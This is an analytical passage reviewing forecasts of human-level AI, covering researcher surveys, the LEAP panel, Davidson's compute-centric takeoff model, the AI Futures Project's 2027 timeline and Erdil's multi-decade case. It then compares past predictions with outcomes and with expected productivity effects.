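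Doubling the number of papers does not necessarily double the knowledge they add. If every paper needs three reviews, the number of reviews rises from 2,400 to about 5,000, while the number of experts who can write them has hardly changed. The conference therefore has the same problem as a firm whose programmers write more code than their colleagues can check. The organisers started reorganising within months rather than decades, but a small academic conference can change its rules with one committee decision, which a hospital or a bank usually cannot do.

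## Forecasts of human-level AI and of its effects

Experiments and statistics describe AI that already exists, so claims about 2030 or 2050 have to rely on forecasts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and every occupation by 2116.

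### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so slow adoption by firms does not explain the 69-year gap between the answers. Earlier surveys found similar gaps. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first of these surveys, which had 352 respondents.

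| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differ by seven decades, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Some people may also have counted physical work for one question but not the other, or considered adoption despite the instructions. The assumption about disruption seems too small a difference to explain the gap. It seems more plausible that people become more cautious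 after thinking about specific jobs, such as a surgeon's, but the survey data are not enough to determine whether this is the cause.

The dates also depend on how researchers combine the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to the three pairs of a year and a probability that each person gave, then averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year in which the average probability reaches 50 percent. Suppose 40 percent of respondents think that some occupation will not be automated for centuries. The average then reaches 50 percent only when everyone else is 83 percent sure that all occupations will have been automated, which could be decades after most of them expect it to happen. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

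Forecasts of human-level AI also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents named the year in which a given probability would be reached, and their answers put human-level AI in 2040. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put it in 2057. This 17-year gap is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, in which the forecast date for AI that can do every task came forward by 13 years. Yet the dates for 32 particular tasks came forward by only one year on average.

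Forecasts for particular tasks are easier to check, and some have already proved badly wrong. In 2023, researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, prove publishable mathematical theorems in 22, and solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. They named computing and mathematics more often than any other field as having jobs that would be among the last to be automated. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 still expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve such a problem, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Electricians still wire new houses, but in November 2026, less than two years after that survey, AI helped mathematicians prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem.

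The 2047 date could therefore be too late or too early. Researchers greatly underestimated AI's progress at one of the most difficult kinds of thinking, but they may also have underestimated how long physical work would take to automate. A later version of the 2023 paper, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which makes selection bias less of a concern.

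### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which asks experts, professional forecasters and members of the public about AI. Its experts disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of them gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 percent.

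The median expert expected AI's effect on society by 2040 to be comparable to that of a "technology of the century". That effect would be very large and would come sooner after the technology's invention than electricity's did. But a panellist could rank AI this highly among inventions while expecting the economy to grow only slightly faster than it does now.

The LEAP panel also considered a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. The institute at first presented the answer as a 23 percent probability, but *Introducing LEAP* now explains that the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match to reality. An expert who was certain that progress would be slower could still give that answer, because panels are seldom unanimous.

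### Davidson's compute-centric model

Readers of a model can at least see which assumption produces the result, whereas a survey gives a date without the reasoning behind it. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how long AI will take to go from readily doing 20 percent of cognitive tasks to readily doing all of them. Davidson counts tasks, including the mental part of physical work, though summaries of the model often refer to jobs. AI can "readily" do a task if organisations that prioritised the necessary changes could make them profitably within a year.

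The method is to divide a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) developers need to train the more capable AI. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten. If people do all the research, he expects effective compute in the largest training runs to grow by about half a factor of ten a year, which is a little more than threefold. The time is then

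4 / 0.5 = 8 years.

Davidson's full model adds bottlenecks that this sum leaves out, which lengthen the transition to about 12 years. It also includes AI's help with research on software and chips, which shortens it to 5 years. When he ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, the median transition time was about 3 years, partly because AI research might be easier to automate than other work. The transition took less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than 12 years in another tenth.

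Effective compute has grown faster than Davidson assumed. The earlier estimates of 12.5-fold and 32-fold growth a year equal 1.1 and 1.5 factors of ten a year. The table shows the results of the same simple division at these rates, for his best guess and for both ends of the range he considers plausible.

| Extra effective compute needed | Davidson's speed (0.5) | 12.5-fold a year (1.1) | 32-fold a year (1.5) |
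|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 years | 11 months | 8 months |
| 10,000 times | 8 years | 3.6 years | 2.7 years |
| 100 million times | 16 years | 7.3 years | 5.3 years |

At recent speeds, his best guess works out to about three or four years, even if AI doesn't speed up research any further. But if the supply of chips tightens, as Epoch AI expects, the speed will fall.

The distance is much less certain than the speed. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the evidence for it "hand-wavy considerations". For example, the brains of more and less capable people differ in size by much less than a factor of ten, which suggests a small distance. But GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, and the step between them seems smaller than the step from doing a fifth of all cognitive work to doing all of it, which suggests a large distance.

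Davidson also assumes milder bottlenecks than Jones and Tonetti do. His value corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67, compared with their 0.3, so the tasks AI cannot yet do hold back the rest less. Alexander found that the intelligence explosion disappears from the model if bottlenecks are severe enough, or if adding researchers hardly speeds up the work. He thought either condition would require values that do not match what economists observe, though he conceded that 100 million artificial researchers would be an unusual case.

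The three-year estimate covers only what AI will be able to do, because the model ignores delays in deployment. When Davidson adjusted the results for this and other omissions, he kept the median of three years but gave a one-in-ten chance of more than 20 years.

 

His model has predicted dates poorly. Its median year for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than the median in the model it built on. It also assumed that investors would not fully recognize AI's importance until about 2034. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that even 2043 now feels late.

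### The AI Futures Project's move to 2027

Among prominent forecasts, those from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, give the earliest dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Neither milestone is quite human-level AI, because people would still do much of the physical work.

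Their main evidence is METR's investigation of Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *前OpenAI研究员改口*, gives the details. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an internal index, and since October 2025 they had gained about 29, or 1.9 times as many. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed. The speedup due to AI is then

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72,

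which matches the figure of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. Both inputs are uncertain. Under other assumptions about how hard the index's questions are, METR's 1.9 could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9, which would put AI's contribution between 1.1 and 2.5. The 80 percent is openly a guess.

Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from this and related data in several ways:

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
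|---|---|
| Recent progress continues at the same pace | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported gains in researchers' productivity keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research that AI can do keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| The gain from each extra point of capability keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

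The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use either Anthropic's data or its staff's estimates of their own productivity.

Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. Lifland and colleagues conclude that the model was wrong. But a measurement this unlikely may also be wrong, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind it. In Epoch AI's October test, two AI models failed to reinvent a recent training method, which is another reason to doubt the measurement.

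Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known member, has changed his forecasts several times. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that his median for human-level AI fell from about 2029 to 2027 after he joined OpenAI in 2022, then rose to 2028 in February 2025. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident, but by November they had changed their forecasts again. Changes of this size suggest that any single date could easily be wrong by a couple of years.

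### Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines

Erdil (April 2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, expected full automation of remote work to take about 20 years, with a 30 percent chance that it would happen within ten. He already considered his views aggressive by most people's standards.

Erdil based his forecast on wages and spending instead of benchmarks. People earn roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide from work that can be done remotely, and the world spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. Spending would have to grow 200-fold to match those wages. That is between seven and eight doublings, which would take seven to eight years at one doubling a year. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000. If the growth rate falls by 30 percent with each doubling, the first five doublings take about 12 years instead of five.

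The slowdown had not begun by the summer of 2026. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July, while Erdil had put the whole industry's revenue in the low tens of billions. AI companies also need not earn as much as the workers they replace. If AI did remote work for a tenth of what people charge, it could take over all remote work with revenue of $2 trillion, only 20 times the July figure.

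Erdil's second argument concerns the chips needed to run AI. He thinks that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. At 10¹⁵ calculations per second for each brain, humanity has about 2,000 times the computing power that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips had at the end of 2024. He expected AI to pass humanity's total comfortably within 20 years. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, AI would pass it in a little over eight years, around 2033.

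He also gave only about a 10 percent chance that progress in algorithms would speed up tenfold within a decade without much more computing power, because research needs experiments and real-world data. METR's findings at Anthropic are some evidence against this estimate, but a doubling of the pace is still far short of a tenfold increase. Rapid progress on benchmarks is weaker evidence against his view. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that Erdil differs from Lifland mainly in how much he thinks benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI.

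### How earlier forecasts have done

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made many predictions that people can now check. The title gives the year they considered most likely, though their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, an event the scenario placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen in December 2027, 32 months after publication.

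The table combines results from their review with some from Todd's.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: best score on a coding benchmark, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*: an AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027*: leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
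| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most LEAP forecasters: 80% time horizon of three hours | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Most LEAP forecasters: share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked fairly well. He had been too cautious himself, expecting AI to score 97 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2030. It had already reached 94 percent by September 2026.

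The most important prediction in *AI 2027* is how much AI will speed up AI research, and its grade is the least settled. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that the speedup was smaller than the scenario had predicted. In November, Lifland and colleagues judged that it was five months ahead of the scenario. The reversal depends largely on METR's estimate, and people who helped write the scenario made both assessments.

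Predictions about society are harder to grade. In the scenario, AI agents sold as personal assistants struggle to find many users in 2025, and this did happen. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts can be checked over a longer period. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that they could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander is Kokotajlo's co-author, but Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with both, were also impressed by Kokotajlo's technical predictions. They were not impressed by his predictions about society.

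Forecasters did better on the economy as a whole. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd notes that they were right. Predicting little change is usually safe over a year or two, so this success is modest and does not show that they would recognise the start of a rapid change.

### Capability in 2027, productivity up 1.4 percent

Forecasters now expect human-level AI much sooner than they did in 2022, but expectations for its economic effects have changed far less. In 2022, AI researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every task by 2060. A year later they predicted 2047, and the AI Futures Project now gives roughly even odds that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed around the end of 2025 expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over three years.

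The two groups answered different questions, so the gap between their forecasts does not measure the delay between AI's arrival and its effects. But the forecasts cover almost the same period. If both are right, then by the end of 2028 AI that can do all of firms' office work will have existed for a year, either available to firms or kept private by its owners, and productivity will hardly have changed.
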